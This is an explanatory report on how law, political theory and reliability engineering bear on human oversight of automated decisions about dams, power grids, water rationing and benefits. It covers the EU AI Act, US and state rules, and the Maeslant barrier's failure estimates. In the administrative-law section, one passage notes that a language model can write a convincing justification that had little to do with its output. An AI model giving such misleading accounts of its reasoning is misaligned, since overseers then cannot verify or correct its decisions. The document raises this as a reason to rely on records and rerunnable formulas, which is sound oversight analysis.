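The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the software whether or not the decision concerns an individual. It applies only to AI systems, and a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A machine-learning system that opens a sluice may therefore fall under the Act even though a fixed rule that opens the same sluice does not.

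The strictest duties apply to uses on a high-risk list. The list includes safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The recitals describe a safety component narrowly, as something that directly protects the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need to function, such as a water pressure monitor. A machine-learning forecast that only lowers the cost of dispatching power plants may not count.

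Article 14 requires systems on the list to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The article requires human confirmation before action only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and two people must normally verify each match. Supervision is generally enough for systems that manage water, energy and benefits.

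Some Asian rules are stricter about the overseer's power to intervene. Malaysia has proposed a right to review by someone with the authority and competence to overrule the machine, and Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, forbids obstructing or disabling the means by which humans control AI, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*. No law, however, can ensure that overseers catch errors.

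The European duties were due to apply in August 2026, but Parliament and the member states postponed them. Their agreement, summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set a new timeline for high-risk areas, including critical infrastructure. That part of the Omnibus is already law. Clubic gives the new dates as December 2027 for the uses on the list and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Until the duties apply, a European water company can run a learned safety system without the oversight that Article 14 describes, although other safety law still applies.

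The main US federal document on this is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It binds federal agencies but not states or private companies. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of infrastructure such as dams and power grids is high-impact. An agency must test a high-impact system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who run it, provide human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

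As first drafted, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback every year. Legislators struck out both requirements. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the user must instead write a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". A company can therefore put an AI system in charge of a power station before it has written a policy for managing the risks. A citizen could easily miss the change, because the Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill, signed on 16 April 2025, as one "requiring shutdowns".

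A less visible amendment may matter more. The act lets state and local government restrict the use of computers only for a compelling public interest. The original bill gave the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as an example of such an interest, but the Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) replaces it with ensuring that the facility develops a policy. The list of examples is not exhaustive, so a county could still argue that a shutdown switch is a compelling interest. A company could respond that legislators deleted that example from the bill.

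Montana is stricter when its own government makes decisions about people. A separate law, the Montana Code Annotated's *Required review* (2025), requires a human in an appropriate responsible position to review any AI recommendation or decision that could affect a person's rights, duties or privileges. The reviewer may reject or change it. This goes further than Article 22 because it covers recommendations and has no exception for consent, but it doesn't require the review to come before the decision takes effect.

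Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 833 would have required California state agencies that run critical infrastructure, including dams and water systems, to have a person monitor their AI systems in real time and approve any plan or action before the system carried it out. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) quotes his argument that AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, "not the other way around."

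Prior approval was difficult to require because no one can approve a correction that has to happen within a second. The bill's exceptions for this problem changed as it was amended. An early version exempted existing systems that a pause for approval would destabilise. The version of July 2025 let an agency's own oversight staff drop prior approval whenever they found it "substantially disruptive", and review the system's actions periodically instead. That exception could have covered almost any system that is useful because it is fast. Cost was another obstacle. The committee's analysis put the total for state agencies at possibly tens of millions of dollars a year. The bill was still in committee on 13 August 2026 and was held there, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025). In practice this ended the bill, because the two-year legislative session closed that month.

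### Who has the right to decide

A legislature can authorise an arrangement that people have good reason to reject, so checking that it is legal is not enough. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) used "algocracy" to mean a system of government that algorithms organise. He argued that people must be able to take part in and understand a public procedure for it to be legitimate. Reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding, and the algorithms that perform best may be the hardest to follow. Danaher was fairly pessimistic about solutions. He doubted that society could simply refuse algorithms, because it would lose real benefits, or that human reviewers or better-informed citizens could keep up with them.

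Danaher modelled his argument on a puzzle that the philosopher David Estlund had raised about rule by experts: if some outcomes are better than others, and some people are better at finding them, why shouldn't those people rule? Applied to software, this reasoning implies that whoever performs better should decide, whether human or machine. Supporters of this view can say that a family flooded by a badly run dam gains nothing from knowing that a human ran it. Estlund's answer was that being right does not give anyone authority over others, much as a surgeon with the correct diagnosis still needs the patient's consent. "Better" also assumes an agreed goal, and in a water shortage people are often fighting about the goal itself. Supporters can concede this and still defend their view for the many decisions where people agree on the goal. For example, everyone wants a relay to disconnect a burning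 power line, so only its performance is left to argue about.

Others believe that people are owed a human decision when something important is at stake for them. A claimant can ask an official to look at her circumstances, and the official has to take responsibility for turning her down. On this view, she is wronged if a machine decides her case, even if it decides correctly. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Aziz Huq, 2020) objects that human deciders are often biased and opaque themselves, and that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. The best reply, which holds even if humans don't make fewer mistakes, is that an official can notice that the form has no box for the claimant's situation and change the question. A program can do this only if somebody foresaw the need. An official who has forty files an hour and no power to depart from the result can't do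 it either.

A third group cares more about whether a rule is public than about who applies it. Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) argues that to guide people at all, rules must be general, published, understandable, consistent, reasonably stable, possible to obey and not retroactive, and officials must apply them as announced. A published catch formula does well by this standard whether a clerk or a computer applies it. A learned system that nobody can interpret does badly even if a person signs off on its output, as does an official who decides by mood.

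A public rule can be harsh or out of date, as the Colorado River table was once Lake Mead fell below the levels it was designed for. Defenders of public rules answer that a rule can include a public exceptions clause, like the one for southern bluefin tuna. Software can still supply a forecast for such a rule, provided the rule names the forecast and people can check how accurate it has been.

A farmer whose water comes from a canal that someone else controls may worry most about who owns and directs the machine. Philip Pettit's republican political theory supports that worry, because it holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives unchecked, even if that person currently behaves well. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined irrigation systems and fisheries that communities had run for generations. It found that in the durable ones, most people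 affected by the operating rules could take part in changing them. Montana's act, by contrast, treats owning and using computers as a fundamental right and protects the owner against the state.

However, public or community ownership does not guarantee fair treatment. A government's own software can treat claimants badly, as Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme did, and a majority of irrigators can vote to make a few neighbours bear the whole shortage. Supporters of such ownership can reply that it matters because it brings control, and that the people affected need some of that control themselves. This is a good reply, but it implies that a community-owned machine also needs public rules and a way to appeal.

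### Tests from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies with more expertise. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looked at how US law controls these agencies. The legislature can't fully judge an agency's work, and the agency's aims may drift from those it was given, for instance if an industry captures it. Both problems also arise with AI. Caputo writes about using AI to govern AI and calls his analysis preliminary, but most of his tests also apply to managing water and benefits.

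**A limited mandate.** The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. An instruction to keep a reservoir's level between two stated heights and never release more than a stated flow would qualify, but "Manage the reservoir well" would not. Courts have applied this test very loosely, and have struck down statutes under it only in 1935. A machine needs a tighter mandate than an agency does, because an agency's staff share many unstated assumptions with the legislators and software may not.

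US courts expect Congress to delegate questions of major significance explicitly, if at all. Caputo suggests that people should decide some matters themselves, or at least instruct and oversee the AI closely. He mentions thresholds for critical risks and the military use of autonomous AI. In resource management, the order in which towns lose their water is another such matter.

A judge who can't tell whether an agency chose the right pollution limit can still check whether it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons. That check is difficult to apply to AI, because a language model can write a convincing justification that had little to do with its output. Courts forbid agencies to do this. Caputo hopes that research into the inner workings of models will eventually make their reasons easier to verify than those of officials. For now, a record of the inputs and a formula that outsiders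 can rerun are much stronger evidence than the system's own explanation.

**Participation.** US agencies must announce most new rules and consider the public's comments. This makes the rules more acceptable and brings in local knowledge. For example, a farmer may know that a channel on the official map silted up years ago.

Caputo also mentions that in 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the laws that give them their powers. The same issue arises whenever an AI agent judges whether an action falls within its own authority, and someone else should make that judgement.

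The comparison is weak in one respect, because an agency consists of people who can lose their jobs, go to court or refuse an unlawful order. These pressures constrain an agency even when nobody applies the formal tests. Software is not subject to them, so a public body that relies on the tests alone is less protected than it would be with an agency.

### A dam gate, a water ration and a refused benefit

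Article 22 of the GDPR does not restrict a controller that sets a reservoir's gate every few minutes, because the controller uses no personal data and makes no decision about an individual. A learned controller that protects a drinking-water dam is probably on the AI Act's high-risk list, but one for a gate that only keeps out floods may not be, because the list covers water supply and does not mention flood defence. A US federal dam would fall under M-25-21 if AI ran its safety functions. In Montana, a private owner would at most have to write a risk management policy, after deploying the controller.

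The case for letting the machine act is strong here because people upstream and downstream mostly agree that the dam must not fail, and a public body can write the mandate in numbers. One decision has to stay with people, which is what farmland to flood if that becomes necessary to save a town in an extreme flood. They should decide this beforehand, with the landowners taking part, so that the controller can carry out the plan at any hour.

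A hypothetical district has 600 units of water for three farms that hold rights to 1,000. Any of four simple rules could divide the 600 units.

| Rule | Farm A (right to 500, since 1990) | Farm B (right to 300, since 1950) | Farm C (right to 200, since 1970) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the same percentage cut | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Oldest right first | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| Equal shares | 200 | 200 | 200 |
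| Highest crop value per unit first (A, then C, then B) | 500 | 0 | 100 |

All four are easy to compute. An optimiser set to maximise the value of the harvest would select the last because it scores highest on that measure, even though it leaves the oldest farm with nothing.

European law gives these farmers little protection. Sharing out water is not a safety function, so the AI Act's strict duties probably don't apply. Article 22 of the GDPR protects a farmer who holds the water right in her own name, but not one who holds it through a company. Germany's test is more useful because it rules out full automation where an authority has discretion, and German water law generally gives the authority discretion over permits to take water. In Montana, a person would have to review the ration if a government body used AI to set it.

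The legitimacy arguments fill some of the gap. The farms, or a body that answers to them, should choose the rule, preferably before they know how dry the year will be. A program can then apply it every week. Someone must be available to hear a farmer who says her meter is broken, and a person should approve any unusually large change. Caputo recommends the same kind of approval when AI allocates a company's safety-testing resources.

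The law is strictest when a machine refuses someone a benefit. A refusal has legal effects, so in the EU an authority may automate it only under a law that permits this and protects the claimant. From December 2027, an AI system that assesses eligibility will also be classed as high-risk there. In the UK, the looser rules would cover many claims, but a disability claim depends on health data, so the stricter rules still apply. Montana requires human review.

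US constitutional law has a way of working out how much procedure a person is owed. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability payments, the Supreme Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the burden on the government. Economists often read this as a formula, under which a safeguard is worth having if

Δp × L > C

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of a wrong decision, L is the harm a wrong decision does and C is the cost of the safeguard per case. Suppose that 4% of a machine's refusals are wrong, a wrong refusal does €3,000 of harm, and a human review costs €30. If reviewers catch half of the errors, Δp is 2% and each review is worth €60, so the office should pay for it. If they catch only a tenth, each review is worth €12 and fails the test.

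Someone who believes people are owed a human decision will reject the second result, because they value human review for more than catching errors. But even they should want reviewers to have the time and power to change an outcome. In one sensible arrangement, the machine grants claims that clearly meet published conditions and sends every other claim to an official, who reads the file before seeing what the machine would have done.

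## Compare the machine with the people it would replace

Handing a task to a machine can be lawful and still be a mistake, because the machine may do it worse than the people it replaces. Whoever decides on the handover needs performance figures for both, on the same task and under the same conditions. These figures can be hard to get. Experts' calculations of how often the machine would fail at the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam have differed by a factor of a hundred.

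The useful measure for equipment that spends most of its life waiting is failure on demand, the probability that it does not work when it is needed. Ten years without a storm are weak evidence that a barrier will close in the next one. The Dutch government's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026) therefore expresses the reliability of closure as the probability that a barrier does not close on any one occasion when it has to.

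### How the Maeslant barrier closes

The Maeslant Barrier protects Rotterdam and Dordrecht from the North Sea. Its two floating gates, each 210 metres wide and 22 metres high, normally rest in docks on the banks so that ships can pass. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier, says on its page *Maeslant Barrier* that the gates close automatically when water is predicted to rise more than 3 metres above the national reference level at Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht.

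*A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes three programs that share the work. One decides whether to close the barrier. Another floods the docks, opens their doors and runs the pumps and valves. The third drives the machines that push the gates into the river, where the gates fill with water and sink to the bottom. In some storms the gates must float up again to let river water out, then sink a second time. All of this software follows rules that engineers wrote, so machine learning did not cause the barrier's troubles.

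The barrier first closed in 2007. On 21 December 2023, Nieuws.nl's *Maeslantkering mogelijk voor de eerste keer spontaan dicht* (2023) reported that it would probably close by itself for the first time, and Schuttevaer's *Hoogwater en storm Pia* (2023) confirmed later that day that it had. A team stood by to watch and take over by hand if necessary, so the barrier acts under supervision, in the sense used for the grid.

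### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10

The design requirement allowed at most 1 failure in 1,000 closures. *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025), a dissertation funded by Rijkswaterstaat, reports that the designers tried to meet this requirement by automating the entire closure, so that human error could not disrupt it. This was reasonable, because closing the barrier takes many steps in the right order during a severe storm, and the staff would rarely have done it for real.

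Soon after the barrier was finished in 1997, experts inside Rijkswaterstaat began to doubt that it met the requirement. The agency decided in 2000 to redo the analysis, and in 2003 the consultancy NRG put the probability of a failed closure at about 1 in 10.

Analysts get such a figure from a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failed closure into smaller failures. They estimate the probability of each smaller failure and combine these probabilities. Suppose two pumps each fail 1% of the time. If the closure fails only when both pumps fail, the probability is 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000. If either pump failing is enough, it is about 2%. The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Identical pumps can share a defect, and then the true probability is much higher.

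The first estimate was too low partly because of how the designers had treated the software. They had made one estimate for all the software tasks together, whereas NRG estimated each task separately. Even the lowest probability that NRG gave a single task was higher than the designers' figure for all of them. The effect of adding up tasks is large. If a closure needs n tasks and each fails with probability q, then

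probability that at least one fails = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is roughly n × q when q is small.

With 20 tasks that each fail once in 1,000 times, to take invented numbers, the software alone would fail about once in 50 closures.

The designers had also assumed that an excellent safety organisation would look after the barrier, but Rijkswaterstaat had not set one up. Although the designers had removed people from the closure, the machine's reliability still depended on the people who maintained it, because a part can break months before anyone needs it. The estimate therefore depends on how often staff test the parts. If a valve breaks on average once in 50 years and staff test it every month, a defect goes unnoticed for half a month on average, and the probability that the valve is broken when a storm arrives is about 1 in 1,200. If they test it every four months, the probability is about 1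 in 300.

Later work on the software supports NRG's pessimism. Beers and colleagues translated the design of the program that runs the pumps and valves, which includes 15,000 lines of low-level code, into a mathematical form that a computer can check. Of the 40 properties they tested, 36 held immediately, and one was fundamentally wrong. They also found that when pumps malfunctioned, the design allowed more pumps to run at once than the electricity supply could support. These findings make a very low failure probability hard to believe, though they don't provide a figure for it.

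### Bringing people back in to make repairs

Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could improve the barrier but could not reduce its failure rate to 1 in 1,000. It then looked at how a looser requirement would affect the dikes further inland. A 2006 study found that with a failure rate of 1 in 100, only 6 to 12 kilometres of dike would need raising, and the agency adopted that rate as the requirement.

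An operator that misses a requirement and then loosens it deserves some suspicion, just as the western Atlantic bluefin limit did. Rijkswaterstaat had a better case for loosening its requirement, which was meant to keep the cities dry, because it had calculated how much more dike the looser figure would need.

The agency made two main improvements to reach 1 in 100. It tied maintenance more closely to risk, and it formalised repair by people during a closure, so that staff could fix failed hardware or software while the storm was under way. The 2005 fault tree, which leaves out these repairs, gives a failure probability of 4 in 100. By 2008 analysts had arrived at an estimate of 1 in 100. A simple formula shows what people would have to achieve to close that gap by themselves:

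failure on demand = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)h

Here p is the probability that the automatic closure fails, r is the share of those failures that people repair in time, and h is the probability that people spoil a closure that would have worked. With p at 4%, people who repaired three-quarters of the failures and spoiled no good closures would bring the total failure probability down to 1%. If they instead spoiled 1 good closure in 500, the total would rise to about 1.2% and miss the requirement. The staff therefore need to be good at repairs and disciplined enough to leave a working machine alone.

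Mooyaart asked five experts to look for improvements using the 2005 analysis. They ranked human recovery from software failures first out of 44 candidates. They may have been biased, because Rijkswaterstaat had since made many of these improvements. Their ranking still fits the history. People are poor at carrying out a long sequence of steps without a mistake, but they can find out why a valve is stuck and think of another way to open it.

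### What the figures mean in years

van den Brink and de Goederen (2017), in *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier*, used an estimate of one closure every ten years. The average time between failed closures is then ten years divided by the failure on demand. They also found that closures become twice as frequent with every 18 centimetres of sea level rise, which halves the result.

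| Figure | Failure on demand | Years between failed closures | After 18 cm of sea level rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requirement | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 2003 reanalysis | 1 in 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 2005 fault tree, without repair by people | 4 in 100 | 250 | 125 |
| Present requirement | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 500 |

At the 2003 figure, a child born in Rotterdam would have had a better than even chance of living through a failed closure.

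A failed closure does not always cause a flood, because the barrier closes at a lower water level than the dikes behind it can withstand. Mooyaart, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Storm surge barrier performance*, found that the leading cause of extreme water levels at Rotterdam is an operational failure during a once-in-100-years storm. If the barrier fails 1 in 100 times when it is needed, that combination occurs about once in 10,000 years. Failure to close still accounts for more than 70% of the flood frequency in Rotterdam, according to Mooyaart, so making the barrier close more reliably would help more than making it stronger or higher.

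The table may be too optimistic because it treats each storm as independent of the last. Storms cluster, and a gate damaged in one closure may not be ready for the next. Van den Brink and de Goederen estimated that the barrier has to close twice within a month about once every 150 years, with an uncertainty of more than a factor of two.

### Why experts still disagree

The barrier closes too seldom for anyone to settle the matter by counting failures. Even if it failed 1 time in 10, it would have a 35% chance of completing its first ten closures, about a century's worth, without a failure.

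The calculation also has serious problems. Its fault trees run to more than 1,200 pages, with over 7,000 further lines in a database. It has been adjusted for decades, and Mooyaart found the current result impossible to reproduce. Regular assessments have often found that the barrier misses even the looser requirement. Rijkswaterstaat responded by adding an alternative way to control the system that fills and empties the gates, but its own reliability experts still say that the analysis omits important ways the barrier could fail and is not good enough to validate.

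Waasdorp's master's thesis, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (2025), estimated that the omissions could raise the probability of failure tenfold or reduce it by up to half. Applying this range to the figure of 1 in 100 gives anything from 100 to 2,000 years between failed closures, which includes the alarming figure from 2003. One of the uncertainties is how reliably people intervene, which nobody has verified, so the repairs that helped to justify the present figure are among its weaker parts.

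EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* reports that two of the six Dutch storm surge barriers failed their legal requirements in 2025, but does not name them. Harold van Waveren, a senior adviser on flood safety, told the programme that maintenance was behind schedule and that the Maeslant barrier's software was due for replacement. He also said the agency had since made technical improvements and was watching the barriers more closely.

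### The Thames Barrier, where people decide

In London, Environment Agency staff use forecasts of the tide, storm surge and river flow to decide whether to close the Thames Barrier, and operators then move the gates. They have closed it more than 200 times since the early 1980s, so the crew gets the regular practice that the Maeslant team lacks. They can also consider circumstances that a water-level threshold leaves out, such as a forecast that looks wrong to experienced staff. But people can hesitate or misjudge a forecast.

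Comparing the two barriers' records is not enough to tell whether people or software do better, because the barriers are built differently. The Thames Barrier has ten openings, the widest of them 61 metres, so if one gate sticks the others still hold back much of the water. The Maeslant barrier has to close a single gap of 360 metres. A good record in London might be due more to the number of gates than to the people in the control room.

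A fairer test would give the Maeslant software and trained operators the same simulated storms, broken pumps and forecasts. Assessors could count the failed closures and the needless ones that stop shipping, and record how many minutes each side took. The figures in the Maeslant dispute all describe the automated barrier, but a case for replacing people must also include figures for human operators.

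The comparison should also include simpler machinery. The oldest Dutch storm surge barrier, on the Hollandsche IJssel, has two gates, one behind the other, each able to close under its own weight without external power. Such a design depends less on both software and operators, although the barrier, completed in 1958, had only one gate until 1976.

### Expected loss per decision

Failure on demand counts every failure as equally bad. Most decisions about resources can go wrong in several ways that differ greatly in cost, so the general comparison uses the expected loss per decision:

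expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + D

Each p is the probability of one kind of failure, the L beside it is the cost of that failure, and D is the average cost of waiting for the decision. In an invented purchasing office, people get 3% of decisions wrong, and each error costs €10,000. A machine would get only 1% wrong, but it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a failure that costs €50 million. The example assumes for now that delay costs nothing.

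| Who decides | Ordinary errors | Rare large failure | Expected loss per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3% × €10,000 = €300 | none | €300 |
| Machine | 1% × €10,000 = €100 | €50 million ÷ 100,000 = €500 | €600 |
| Machine, largest loss capped at €5 million | €100 | €5 million ÷ 100,000 = €50 | €150 |

The uncapped machine makes a third as many errors but costs twice as much. A trial would probably miss the extra cost, because 1,000 trial decisions have only about a 1% chance of including the large failure. The office would most likely conclude that the machine costs €100 per decision and buy it.

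With the cap, this machine becomes cheaper than people. Any cap below €20 million would have this effect, and an office can impose one with, for example, a spending limit that the machine cannot change.

Delay can also reverse the result. If waiting for a person costs more than €300 per decision, even the uncapped machine does better. Delay outweighs everything else for a relay on the electricity grid, but an extra day costs almost nothing for a water permit that takes effect next spring.

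The word "none" in the table also needs checking, because people cause rare disasters too, such as when a trader hides mounting losses or a clerk pays the wrong company. Listing catastrophes only for the machine biases the comparison against it. If the staff in the example also had a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing €50 million, they would cost €800 per decision and the uncapped machine would be the better choice.

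The probability of the rare failure is usually the least reliable number in the comparison. The capped machine is cheaper than people only if its large failure happens less than once in 25,000 decisions, so a fourfold error in the estimate would wipe out its advantage. The first Maeslant estimate was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Engineers can inspect a cap to see whether it works, so it is a sounder basis for a decision than a very small probability that nobody can check.

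Some people object to using expected loss at all, because a low average can include a small chance of ruin. An office that makes 10,000 decisions a year with the uncapped machine has roughly a 10% chance each year of losing €50 million. A national treasury could absorb that loss, but it would bankrupt a small irrigation district, even though the average across many districts is low. Software errors also tend to occur together, since one fault can spoil every decision made that day, while a tired clerk spoils a few. And expected loss counts a euro lost by a claimant living on benefits the same as a euro lost by the state.

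Defenders of expected loss can answer most of these objections by first ruling out unacceptable options, such as any with more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of bankruptcy, and then using expected loss to choose among the rest. They can also give more weight to losses to poor people. The people who set the goal should choose those limits and weights before they see which option wins.

### Energy savings in a cold European week

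Benefits need the same scrutiny as failures, since suppliers tend to offer one figure for "AI" when its applications differ a great deal. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares several applications using a computer model of the power system during one very cold week in Europe, when heating demand strained the grid.

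The most useful application was load reduction, which RAND likens to cruise control for commercial and industrial buildings. It continuously adjusts heating and cooling to keep the building at the right temperature with less energy. In the model, it more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Load shifting moves consumption to cheaper hours, for instance by starting a washing machine in the evening. It improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand but had little effect on prices. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing.

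A buyer can't add these benefits together, because van Soest and colleagues found that combining applications did not necessarily improve energy security in every respect. They also caution that their method may have missed supply-side benefits, including any from the wind turbines. The 10% saving is for a cold week, when saved energy is most valuable, so it is not a forecast of a year's savings. A building owner would also want to know how much of that saving a well-set timer or a better thermostat could achieve.

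RAND lists risks that the 10% figure does not include. An AI system might act erratically in a natural disaster that was rare in its training data, or improve the grid's overall performance by diverting energy from old, inefficient homes. These risks belong with the rare, large failures in the expected-loss formula, and a buyer who looks only at the savings treats that part as zero. The size of the possible loss varies greatly between applications. If load shifting goes wrong in one household, the laundry is delayed, so even a small benefit may justify it, but software that can cut off heating to a district in January needs a much stronger case.

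### When many operators delegate at once

A comparison of one machine with one person can also mislead, because the result may depend on what everyone else uses. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, simulated a grid on which many operators each pursue their own interest. Some run power plants and others buy power for consumers. In simplified form, the payoff of a power plant that produces P is

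payoff = −(αP² + βP) − λ × |demand + losses − generation|

The first part is the cost of production, with α and β as constants. The second is a penalty that every operator incurs when supply and demand across the grid don't match, and λ is large enough to make all of them care about the mismatch. The operators take turns adjusting, and in the original model they end up close to the best outcome for the whole system.

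The researchers then gave AI abilities to a growing share of the operators. In separate runs, AI let operators decide more often, choose the best option more reliably, or consider more options and information. Only the last ability caused trouble. Once enough operators had it, the system tended to settle into a worse state and stay there. The operators without AI seemed to slow the effect of other operators' poor decisions.

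This working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and Tapia and colleagues stress that the result comes from one algorithm and one model of a grid. If real grids behave similarly, a pilot at a single company could show a genuine gain that disappears when its neighbours buy the same kind of system. The company could not see this in its own figures, so a regulator who can see the whole grid would have to repeat the comparison as more operators hand control to machines.

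## Decide where a person must approve, supervise or stay out

A machine that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces still makes some, and most organisations ask a person to catch them. This can work, but it can also waste the person's time or introduce new mistakes. The result depends on which parts of the task the person keeps and whether they have the time and means to disagree with the machine for good reasons.

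### Automating four functions separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Two storm surge barriers with the same purpose automate these functions to quite different degrees.

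| Function | Maeslant Barrier | Thames Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Instruments | Instruments |
| Analysing it | Software forecasts the water level | Staff interpret forecasts of tide, surge and river flow |
| Choosing an action | Software compares the forecast with a set height | Staff decide |
| Carrying it out | Software runs the closure while a team stands by | Operators move the gates |

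An older scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer that acts and ignores the person. At one of the middle levels, the computer announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless someone objects in time. This is supervision, even if a supplier calls it approval, because the computer would go ahead with the operator out of the room.

Dividing a task into steps helps an organisation keep people in those where they matter most. A fisheries office could use software to read vessel reports and search for unusual catches, but leave staff to decide whether to close a fishing ground. The earlier steps still influence the later ones, though. If software picks three of forty documents for a benefits official to read, her decision depends on how it chose them, which she didn't see.

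The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) advises organisations to treat a system as if it were making the decisions itself when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a proposed degree of automation first by how it affects the workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills of the people who remain, and second by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. There is a practical reason to consider the people first, though buyers usually start with reliability. If software chooses every routine release from a dam, the operator has less work but also knows less about the state of the reservoir when she suddenly has to take over.

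### The time test

Approval is impossible if the decision has to come faster than a person can understand it. As a rough condition:

t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ < T

Here t₁ is the time a person needs to notice the proposal, t₂ to understand it, t₃ to decide and t₄ to have the action carried out. T is the time until the action comes too late. A relay that disconnects a faulty line fails the test by a wide margin. Grid dispatch allows about five minutes, which is enough when the new schedule resembles the last one. An unusual schedule takes much longer to understand, so the test is hardest to pass when a second opinion would be most useful.

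A few minutes can be enough for a person to act if people made the difficult choices beforehand. When Winter Storm Uri hit Texas in February 2021, the grid's frequency was at or below 59.4 hertz for just over four minutes. The grid could have lasted nine minutes at 59.4 hertz before failing, according to the state supreme court's opinion in a dispute that followed, *Public Utility Commission of Texas v. Luminant Energy Company LLC* (Hecht, 2024). ERCOT, the grid operator, already had a protocol that required it to start blackouts. Without it, nobody could have worked out in nine minutes when to cut customers' power and how much to cut.

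Supervisors also need enough time to notice a problem and stop it before it does harm. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators blamed her distraction, but also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was supervising, as the EDPS recounts. Her job was to watch for hours without intervening and then react within seconds, which people do badly.

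The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general difficulty of supervising automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", because the operator can't follow the computer's calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

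If a task fails the time test, people can still set the rule and its limits in advance and examine the record afterwards. But a task isn't urgent just because a machine can do it quickly. Physics sets the deadline for a relay, while an AI agent that can order pumps in two seconds has no such deadline, and the office could hold every order until the afternoon with almost no harm.

The number of approvals required over a whole day also has to be manageable. Someone who has to approve each of the 300 steps an agent takes will soon approve them without reading. It makes more sense to let the agent read files and run simulations freely, and to require approval when it spends money, sends an instruction or changes a record that others rely on.

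### A proposal for infrastructure

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a way to match oversight to sectors of critical infrastructure. They write about embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, drones and vehicles. Three of their four modes correspond to acting alone, supervision and approval. In the fourth, which they call human-in-command, people set the goals, the safety limits and the conditions for escalation, and the system works only within them. In simplified form, their assignments are:

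| Sector | Routine work | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy: inspecting lines, pipelines and wind farms | Supervision or approval | Human-in-command in large outages |
| Transport: vehicles, drones and ships | Supervision | Approval or human-in-command in emergencies |
| Water, wastewater and digital networks | Supervision of inspections | Approval if an intervention affects safety or service |
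| Health and hospital logistics | Approval | Human-in-command for strategic or ethical decisions |
| Food and farming | Supervision | Approval if failure could affect safety, the environment or supply |
| Space and other harsh places | Acting alone or supervision | Human-in-command for choices about the whole mission |

In this table, the consequences of an error matter more than the sector. Within a single power grid, Sharma and Pursiainen would let software balance loads on its own in milliseconds but would require a person to approve restoring service after an outage. A system may therefore need several modes at once or need to switch between them. Sharma and Pursiainen would allow high autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

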